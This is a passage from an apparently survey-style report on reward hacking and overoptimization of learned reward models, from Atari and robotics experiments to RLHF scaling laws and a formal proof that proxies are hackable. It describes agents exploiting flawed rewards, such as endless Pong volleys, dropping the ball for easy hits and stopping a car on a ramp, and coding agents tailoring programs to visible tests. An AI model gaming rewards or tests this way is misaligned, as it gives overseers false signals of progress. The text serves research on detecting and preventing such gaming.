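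The agents trained with only early labels did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, where each player scores when the other misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It then played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The normal method's results in Pong came close to those of training on the real score.

Christiano and colleagues blame a shift in the occupancy distribution, meaning how much time the policy spends in each situation. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons don't cover. The reward model therefore captures only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part can produce behavior nobody wanted. In Pong, an untrained agent misses nearly every ball, so early comparisons probably contain many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that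 missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good, and the agent could then maximize its predicted reward by volleying endlessly.

New labels would not automatically fix this. As with the boat that raced up and down one straight stretch, no single clip could show the problem, and human raters had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip. Two clips of volleying would be a tie, so comparing them would not lower the reward model's score for volleys. The correction has to come from a pair in which the agent happens to win a point in only one clip.

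The experiment also doesn't show whether the problem was the lack of updates or the lack of relevant examples. A reward model fitted only to incompetent play might mislead any agent that improves. A fairer test would freeze the reward model after it had also learned from competent play.

### Freezing a successful reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen and updated reward models on nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward model for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over the run. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

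New agents trained with a fully trained reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback, even though good guidance from the first step should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues plot only one run for each game, so their charts don't show how much the failure varied between runs.

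The researchers chose these exploration games because agents rarely make progress in them without demonstrations. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain no points and end in a tie, which leaves the reward model with fewer informative comparisons. Comparisons also carry little information about the size of a reward, because the label is the same whether a 10-point clip loses to an 11-point clip or a 100-point clip.

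Ibarz and colleagues trace the exploits partly to timing. When they added up rewards over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play, the reward models trained on simulated labels generally matched the score well, but the match was looser over 25 steps, the length of a clip. An agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late. For example, if the reward for picking up a key in Montezuma's Revenge begins while the agent is still walking toward it, the agent could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away, without ever picking it up.

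The frozen reward models came from runs in which the original agents had played well, so the loopholes were present in reward models that had just trained good agents. Online feedback had contained the loopholes, in this report's terms, but had not removed them. Either the original agents had never found them, or new labels had corrected the agents whenever they started to exploit one.

The results also fit poorly with the relocation view, which predicts that a policy will exploit a frozen reward model if it trains for long enough. Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games, so 50 million steps were apparently not enough there. In Pong, one of the six, the frozen reward model had learned from labels collected throughout training, including labels on skilled play, which may be why the endless volleys did not return. The agents also used a different learning algorithm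 from Christiano and colleagues' and started from demonstrations, so the two Pong results are not directly comparable.

### Hacking while new labels arrive

Ibarz and colleagues report that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen". They take this as evidence that a human who keeps giving feedback during training can effectively prevent reward hacking in Atari games.

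The researchers saw no persistent reward hacking in the online runs, but they did see shorter episodes of it. In some runs, the score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. This is what one would expect if the agent found an exploit, used it more and more, and then lost the reward for it once enough clips had been labeled as bad. The researchers compare the process to adversarial training, which Bukharin and colleagues later used to repair reward models.

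The evidence about human raters is weaker. Most runs used a simulated rater that knew the game score, labeled clips immediately after every 100,000 steps and made no mistakes except in the tests of label noise. The human raters were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and each game and label schedule had only one run with them. Their labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

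Some of this was due to careless labeling. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people mislabeled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. When they added mistakes at that rate to simulated labels, performance barely changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

The other cause was reward shaping, in which people tried to help by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be making progress, instead of judging only outcomes. For example, they favored clips where the agent appeared to explore in a particular direction, hoping to encourage exploration. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent gets stuck repeating something useless because the reward model rewards it. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked the agent down for dying, which doesn't lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting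 the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as a mismatch between the raters' goals and the game's, and they discuss reward hacking separately. That seems fair for Montezuma's Revenge, since someone could reasonably want an agent to stay alive. It's harder to defend for the dropped ball, which no rater can have wanted. The agent had learned to exploit the raters' habits, and because the same raters supplied the new labels, further feedback could easily have reinforced the problem.

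Shaping isn't always harmful. In the racing game Enduro, the raters in Christiano et al. tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score. This may have worked because progress toward passing a car usually ends in passing it, while an agent can hit a ball indefinitely without scoring.

### Training new agents on learned rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later studied the frozen test in its own right in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that if a reward model can train only the agent it was trained alongside, the method has really learned a policy, with the reward model as a training aid, rather than a reward function. A developer who needs only that policy can discard the reward model, but one who wants to reuse it, perhaps with a better algorithm or a larger network, needs to know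 whether it can train a new agent.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns true reward mostly for moving forward quickly. Each reward model learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, from about 20,000 to 160,000 steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. They then froze each reward model and trained five new agents on it.

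More training between rounds made the original agents better and the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a highly trained agent fills the dataset with clips of good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running but learns little about the clumsy movements of a new agent. This may not be reward hacking, since a new agent could score badly because the reward model gives a beginner poor guidance, without ever finding behavior that the reward model overrates.

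A second experiment shows more clearly how a reward model can contain an undiscovered exploit. The agent moves around a grid with two rooms and earns true reward for staying in the inner one. Because the original agents rarely left that room, the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and some reward models gave parts of it very high scores by accident. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this grid. In another, simpler grid, longer training between rounds did not noticeably hurt new agents, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards are simple and that fixes which work at this scale may not work at a larger one.

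Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) found in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that hacking can return even as labels accumulate. They tested several methods on four simulated tasks: dosing insulin, controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and watering tomatoes on a small grid. In the tomato task, the agent earns true reward only the first time it visits each tomato. One method was a version of Christiano and colleagues' procedure that added 361 new simulated comparisons in each round.

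After about 1,800 comparisons, this method produced an agent that stayed at a single tomato. In many of those comparisons, the better run had visited more tomato squares, and the reward model had learned to score entering a tomato square as good every time, even when the tomato was already wet. The simulated rater compared whole runs of 100 steps, so short clips can't explain the mistake. Over further rounds, performance improved and then got worse again.

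One reason may be that each round trained a policy on a fixed reward model before the rater judged any of its behavior, so the policy could have come to rely entirely on an exploit before any correction arrived. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that other methods could sometimes match theirs with enough labels, but the results of those methods were so unstable that a developer without access to the true reward would not know which round's policy to keep.

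Another method failed because it used the wrong comparisons. It started from a hand-written reward that the agent could hack by standing at a sprinkler, from which every tomato looked watered, and it learned a correction from comparisons between runs of the current policy. All these runs headed for the sprinkler. The rater preferred the ones that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the reward for that route went up and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. As with the volleys in Pong, comparing runs that all use the same exploit does not show what the agent should be doing.

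Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method compares the current policy with a reference policy. The reference can be quite poor as long as it behaves differently from the current policy; in the tomato task, it watered only a few of the tomatoes. When the rater prefers the reference, the method mostly lowers the reward for what the current policy did, rather than raising the reward for what the reference did. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks within the label budgets they tried. They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference, but the proof requires strong assumptions, including error-free comparisons of every relevant pair of runs.

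They then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, the new policies came close to the best achievable results. Much longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. This deterioration supports their advice to train a new policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair, a limit developers can state in advance.

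All these labels were simulated, and buying as many from people would be expensive. The pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons per round, each between two complete lockdown policies, and few people would be qualified to judge them.

### Online updates for language models

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move among language model researchers from fixed reward models to ones updated during training. It proposes updating the reward model on groups of answers from the current policy, without new human labels. This could make the scores more consistent on unfamiliar answers. It's less clear how it would correct the score of an answer that the reward model already overrates, since the method adds no new information about what people want.

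In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), training alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, with a simulator choosing the preferred answers. The paper reports that earlier algorithms of this kind "tank" after a certain number of batches, even though new labels keep arriving. Known remedies, such as a lower learning rate, prevented the collapse but made the results worse. A small change to the rule for updating the policy prevented it without that drawback. Unstable training, rather than reward hacking, may have caused the collapse, in which case a developer watching only for exploits might have misdiagnosed it.

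The penalties that Baldo and colleagues add during training are also a form of online correction. Their system uses a language model to search for undesirable patterns in the answers that training is currently reinforcing, where a new exploit would show up first. The search runs alongside training, so training doesn't pause for it.

### A rater who sees the exploit in time

Online correction depends on someone seeing the exploit before it does lasting damage, and in the Atari experiments that depended on which clips were sampled for comparison. Ibarz and colleagues' schedule works out to roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps early in training but only about 5, or ten clips, near the end. At least one of those ten clips is almost certain to show an exploit that takes up half the agent's playing time, but the chance falls to about 10% for an exploit that takes up 1%.

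These odds are acceptable in a video game. The agent loses few points to an exploit that occupies 1% of its time, and if the exploit earns a high reward, the agent will use it more often and raters will soon notice. The same odds would be unacceptable for an irreversible action, such as giving a patient a fatal dose of insulin.

Delays in labeling also matter. The simulated rater labeled clips after every 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play. Human raters labeled them about every six hours, and by then the agent had played for roughly another 22 hours without new labels. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, 750 comparisons an hour, one person could label all 6,800 in about nine hours, so checking more often would have taken fairly little work in Atari. It takes much more when an expert must read a long answer or follow a complicated plan to make each judgment.

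Seeing the exploit also doesn't help if the rater approves of it. The contractors in the Pong experiment watched the agent hit the ball and approved, and raters in another experiment were fooled by a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In both cases, more frequent labels from the same people would have made the reward model more confident in the same mistake.

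## How overoptimization grows with optimization and shrinks with better reward models

Researchers could check a reward model for Atari against the game's own score. Summaries and answers to questions have no such score, so researchers have to ask people whether a language model has really improved.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, studied overoptimization using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, then optimized policies against it to varying degrees. People compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' own. Light optimization made the summaries better. With more optimization, people's ratings fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually those predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

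The researchers also tested ROUGE, a hand-written measure that scores a summary by how much of its wording it shares with a reference summary. When they drew many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with any of their reward models. Learning the reward had therefore not removed overoptimization, but it allowed a good deal of useful optimization before quality declined. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on a learned reward to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

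### A gold reward model in place of people

Each point on a curve like this takes many human judgments to measure, and comparing reward models of different sizes takes a new curve for each. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgments by using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, almost always without a KL penalty.

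One prompt in the paper is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90, its highest score so far, but the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model is a convenient stand-in for human judgment and makes its own errors. Here it rated the pothole above the sponge, which most people would probably not have done.

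### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score, set to 0 for the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

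Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several shapes, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 draws well. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

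The two coefficients roughly match two of the Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy's only fault were random noise, the gold score would also rise linearly, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional error. They attribute β mostly to extremal error, which occurs on answers unlike the training data. Causal errors would look much like regressional ones in these curves, so the coefficients can't separate all four effects.

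No formula was found that predicted the proxy score itself, and simple fits gave values that were too low at high KL divergence. This matters because a developer normally sees only the proxy score and can't tell from its steady rise whether the true reward has peaked.

### Where true reward peaks

For best-of-n, true reward is R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where true reward peaks at α²/(4β). True reward returns to the starting policy's level at d = α/β, which is twice as far out in d and therefore four times as many nats.

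For reinforcement learning, the slope of true reward is α − β ln d − β, so true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times as many nats.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, values invented for illustration. True reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws, and returns to zero at 16 nats. The last column of the table shows what happens if a better reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged.

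| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 147 draws to 24 million. Nobody is likely to draw 24 million answers to one prompt, so with the better reward model this method would not reach the decline in practice, even though the formula still includes one.

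Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β, because β appears inside an exponential. With α = 1, the peak is at about 20 nats when β = 0.4 and about 106 nats when β = 0.3. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before the peak. A modest error in estimating β can also put the expected peak far from the actual one, which makes it hard to contain reward hacking by stopping in time.

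### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models were consistently better. With the policy and data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and the whole improvement came from a lower β. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

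More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave a loss of 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

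Reward models trained on human judgments show a similar pattern. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human rater, but it was still biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training a policy hard against that reward model could therefore encourage padding.

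Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the law for data that Gao and colleagues could not find. In their model, the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and reveals nothing about the others, so the most anyone can do with it is find the best of those 2M. The best of N normal draws is on average about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, which grows very slowly. Separately, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). Putting the two limits together,

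gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. The bound holds however cleverly someone fits the reward model. It also explains why true reward at first rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

Experiments testing the law used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. A curve based on √(ln M) fit these peaks closely, and much better than one based on M or √M. It still fit reasonably well when noise flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fit equally well, so the exact form is uncertain.

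Either way, more data helps only a little. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only 40%. The law also implies that a developer with ten times as much data should let the policy move only about 2.3 nats further from its starting point.

The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so that a judgment about one answer gives no information about a similar one. This should count against the theory, because the purpose of a reward model is to generalize between similar answers, and it makes the law's good fit a little surprising. The experiments also reused a fixed pool of answers from the starting policy and trained no policy, so they don't show whether the law holds in reinforcement learning.

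Outside such controlled comparisons, size is a much poorer guide to how well a reward model resists hacking. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one hacked. On average, the models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time, and each did badly on at least one type of hack. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time in a category called hedge stripping. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types. These models came from different developers, who presumably used different data and methods, so the smooth trend that Gao and colleagues found by varying only size can't be expected to hold across them.

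### Accuracy and resistance to optimization

Larger size and more training data both make a reward model more accurate, and Gao and colleagues suspected that accuracy itself protects it from overoptimization. They guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

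Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a clear exception. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers and write a verdict on which is better. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge short stories. Some wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. They then used each reward model to train policies, and a 32-billion-parameter gold model rated those policies. The reward models stayed fixed while the policies trained.

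Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out stories at every size, but those that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The clearest case is a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned first, whose accuracy rose from 60% to 83% with training. The policy that learned from it reached a gold Elo rating of 803, a higher peak than the policy that learned from the untrained reward model, but then fell to 501. At the same point in training, the other policy was at 542.

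One weakness of this result is that the gold model also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared some biases with the reward models that did the same. Another is that the two kinds of reward model were trained with different methods. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. The benefit of size fits better with earlier work. Among the reward models that gave only a verdict, larger ones trained better policies, even when the reward models compared were all bigger than the policy.

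### Retraining in rounds

Online feedback should reduce extremal error, because it keeps the training data close to the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much true reward developers gain by retraining the reward model in rounds. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k, so the total true reward is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

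With k rounds, true reward ends βd ln k higher than with a single round. If α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 12.2, one round would bring true reward back to where it started, two would end at 3.4, and four at 6.8. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The α term doesn't change, so retraining doesn't reduce regressional error.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, as if each round continued in a straight line from the last. Gao and colleagues warn that the estimate must fail for large k, because the formula doesn't hold over very short distances. Another sign that it fails is that, if every round stopped at its own peak, k rounds would raise true reward k times as much as one round, so true reward could grow forever.

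Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labeled 1,000 new prompts each round. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, but for most versions of the method, gains in gold score tailed off after the third round. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every version.

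Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was also much safer than continuing with the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. This undermines the estimate, because distances can add up only if each round continues from the last. The failures to recover also show a limit of fresh labels that didn't appear in the Atari experiments. Correcting the reward model may not be enough to make a policy unlearn an exploit it has learned thoroughly.

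### More capable policies

In the cases discussed so far, the reward model improves while the policy stays about the same. In practice both improve, and the relocation view predicts that a more capable policy will find exploits a weaker one would miss.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that overoptimization often happens with hand-written rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the agent's network a hundred to ten thousand times larger. For five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly and the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

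In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward measures average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the network learns to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never need to brake, so average speed goes up even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

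Increases in capability other than size also reduced true reward. Longer training did so in Riverraid, and finer control of the car's acceleration did so in the traffic task. The flawed reward was positively correlated with the true reward in most of the tasks, including some with severe hacking, so a flawed reward did not have to be obviously bad to be hacked.

More capability did not always hurt. Another Riverraid reward was given for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. The count of five out of nine is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers designed the flaws. In the insulin task, for instance, they rewarded the patient's health but defined the true reward as the cost of treatment.

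Gao and colleagues expected something similar with learned rewards but didn't find it. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gave better answers before optimization and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the traffic task, small networks never found the strategy of stopping on the ramp. A language model of either size can already produce almost any sentence, so training only has to raise the probability of those the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues also compared their policies at equal distances from the starting point, while Pan and colleagues compared theirs after training, however far each had moved. Finally, Gao and colleagues tested only two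 policy sizes, and a threshold like the one in the traffic task could easily lie above both.

Later studies of language models disagree about the direction:

- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weak language model checking their answers against a list of criteria. Larger policies gave better answers according to a stronger panel of judges. But among the criteria that the weak checker newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. This is close to Gao and colleagues' result.
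- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that work with images as well as text and found that larger ones hacked less. The lowest rate it reports, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better of two rewards, was still 11.9%. With the worse reward, size did not rescue the model.
- *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long programming tasks and compared their scores on one set of tests with their scores on a hidden set. All the agents did about equally well on the first set, but the less capable ones did much worse on the hidden one. The gap also grew with the length of the program.

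The SpecBench result is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found. This is plausibly because an agent that can write the whole program has little need to cheat, while a weaker agent may be able to pass the first set of tests only by tailoring its program to them. Capability helps an agent both find exploits and do the task properly, so whether it increases cheating depends on which is easier. In the traffic task, the honest strategy always scored worse than the exploit, so nothing discouraged the larger networks from using the exploit.

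### Methods with no separate reward model

Quality also rises and then falls under DPO and similar methods, in which the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to their own results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula fit surprisingly well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall that depends on d, but they don't show which equation describes it.

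Larger models did much better. Under the same constraint, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three methods, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. Small models also relied more on simple features such as answer length, which explained much more of the 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward than of the larger models'.

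In DPO, the policy and the reward model are the same network, so a larger one is better at both jobs, and Rafailov and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two effects. Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately and found that only the reward model's size made much difference to overoptimization. The same may be true in DPO, so Rafailov and colleagues' results aren't evidence that more capable policies are safer.

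The loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Both probabilities can therefore fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls more. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly ones nobody has judged. The researchers showed this by training a network on a single comparison between two paths in a small simulated decision tree. Under all three methods, both paths became less likely and some paths absent from the data became quite likely.

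For language models, quality improved at first as the probability of preferred answers fell, and declined only after that probability had fallen further. The early drop seems to be a necessary part of learning.

### Whether the errors shrink or vanish

In Gao and colleagues' formulas, overoptimization vanishes only if β is zero, since any positive β produces a peak. They found that β falls as reward models grow, but not that it reaches zero. The trend is logarithmic, so β falls by about the same amount with each doubling in size and would reach zero at some finite size if the trend continued. The data give little reason to expect this, because the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model and the trend could flatten out at any larger size. Even if β were zero, that would mean only that the proxy agreed with the gold model, whose labels can differ from what people want.

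Other kinds of learned or automated reward produce the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy to answer medical questions, using a reward based on a list of criteria. The policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward rose to 72%.

Whether shrinking errors are enough depends on how fast optimization grows in the meantime. Best-of-n needs rapidly increasing numbers of draws to optimize further, so a moderately better reward model can delay the decline past any realistic number of draws. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training ten times as long uses about a hundred times as many nats. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 extra nats.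 The two figures are not strictly comparable, because reinforcement learning needs many more nats than best-of-n for the same improvement. But a developer who increased training steps and comparisons by the same factor would probably still reach the peak eventually, and would then have to improve the reward model in some other way or stop.

These projections also assume that the curves stay smooth. Gao and colleagues caution that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. True reward can also fall suddenly without deliberate manipulation. This happened with four of Pan and colleagues' nine rewards as network size increased, and the results for smaller networks gave no reason to expect it.

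## What the formal results on hackable proxies prove

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that a proxy that differs from the true reward almost always leaves something to exploit if the policy is free to choose its actions at random. A proof can cover every possible policy, while experiments cover only the policies that someone has trained. The result supports the relocation view on whether an exploit exists, but it does not establish whether training finds the exploit or how much harm it does. Other theorems answer those questions only by adding assumptions.

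### The definition and the theorem

Skalse and colleagues work with finite sets of states (situations) and actions. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less.

A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

proxy value of π′ > proxy value of π, and true value of π′ < true value of π.

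A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. This is always the case if the rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The theorem shows that these are the only cases when the policy set contains all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. Unless one of the rewards is trivial, then, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any policies differently from the true reward.

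A proxy reward can rank actions correctly and still misrank gambles between them. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between actions a, b and c, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The two rankings agree, but the proxy exaggerates how much better a is than b. It therefore favors some gambles between a and c over b, even though the designers would prefer b.

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
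|---|---|---|
| Always b | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a 40% of the time, c 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Always a | 3.0 | 2.0 |

For a single choice like this, an unhackable proxy has to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A reward model is unlikely to meet that standard even if it predicts every comparison correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer would get these proxy rewards if people chose a over b 88% of the time and b over c 73% of the time. But people may agree more often about a and b because the difference is easier to see, not because it matters more. Accuracy on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the error, since the reward model picks the better action in every pair.

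### Why different rewards leave room for a bad trade

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the number of times the policy takes action a in state s, on average and with later times counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Start from a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes to its probabilities can shift the visit counts F in any direction that the environment allows.
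2. Each reward divides these shifts into those that raise the policy's value and those that lower it. Because the value is a weighted sum, the boundary between them is flat, like a line across a page.
3. If the two rewards have different boundaries, there is a wedge between them. Every shift inside it raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, so the rewards are hackable.
4. If the boundaries are the same, the rewards either agree about every shift or disagree about every shift. If they disagree, they are hackable. If they agree, they also agree everywhere else, because a weighted sum changes at the same rate everywhere, and so they are equivalent.

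In the three-action example, suppose the policy starts by always choosing b, then shifts probability x to a and y to c. Its true value changes by x − y and its proxy value by 2x − y. The wedge contains every shift in which y is more than x but less than 2x. The gamble in the table has x = 0.4 and y = 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds even if we consider only policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. For example, suppose a policy chooses action a 90% of the time and action b otherwise. Changing to action a 94% of the time and action c otherwise raises the proxy value from 2.80 to 2.82 but lowers the true value from 1.90 to 1.88. The harm is much smaller, but the rewards are still hackable.

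Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using a reward model only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then checking the policy itself before deployment.

### Finite sets of policies and simplified rewards

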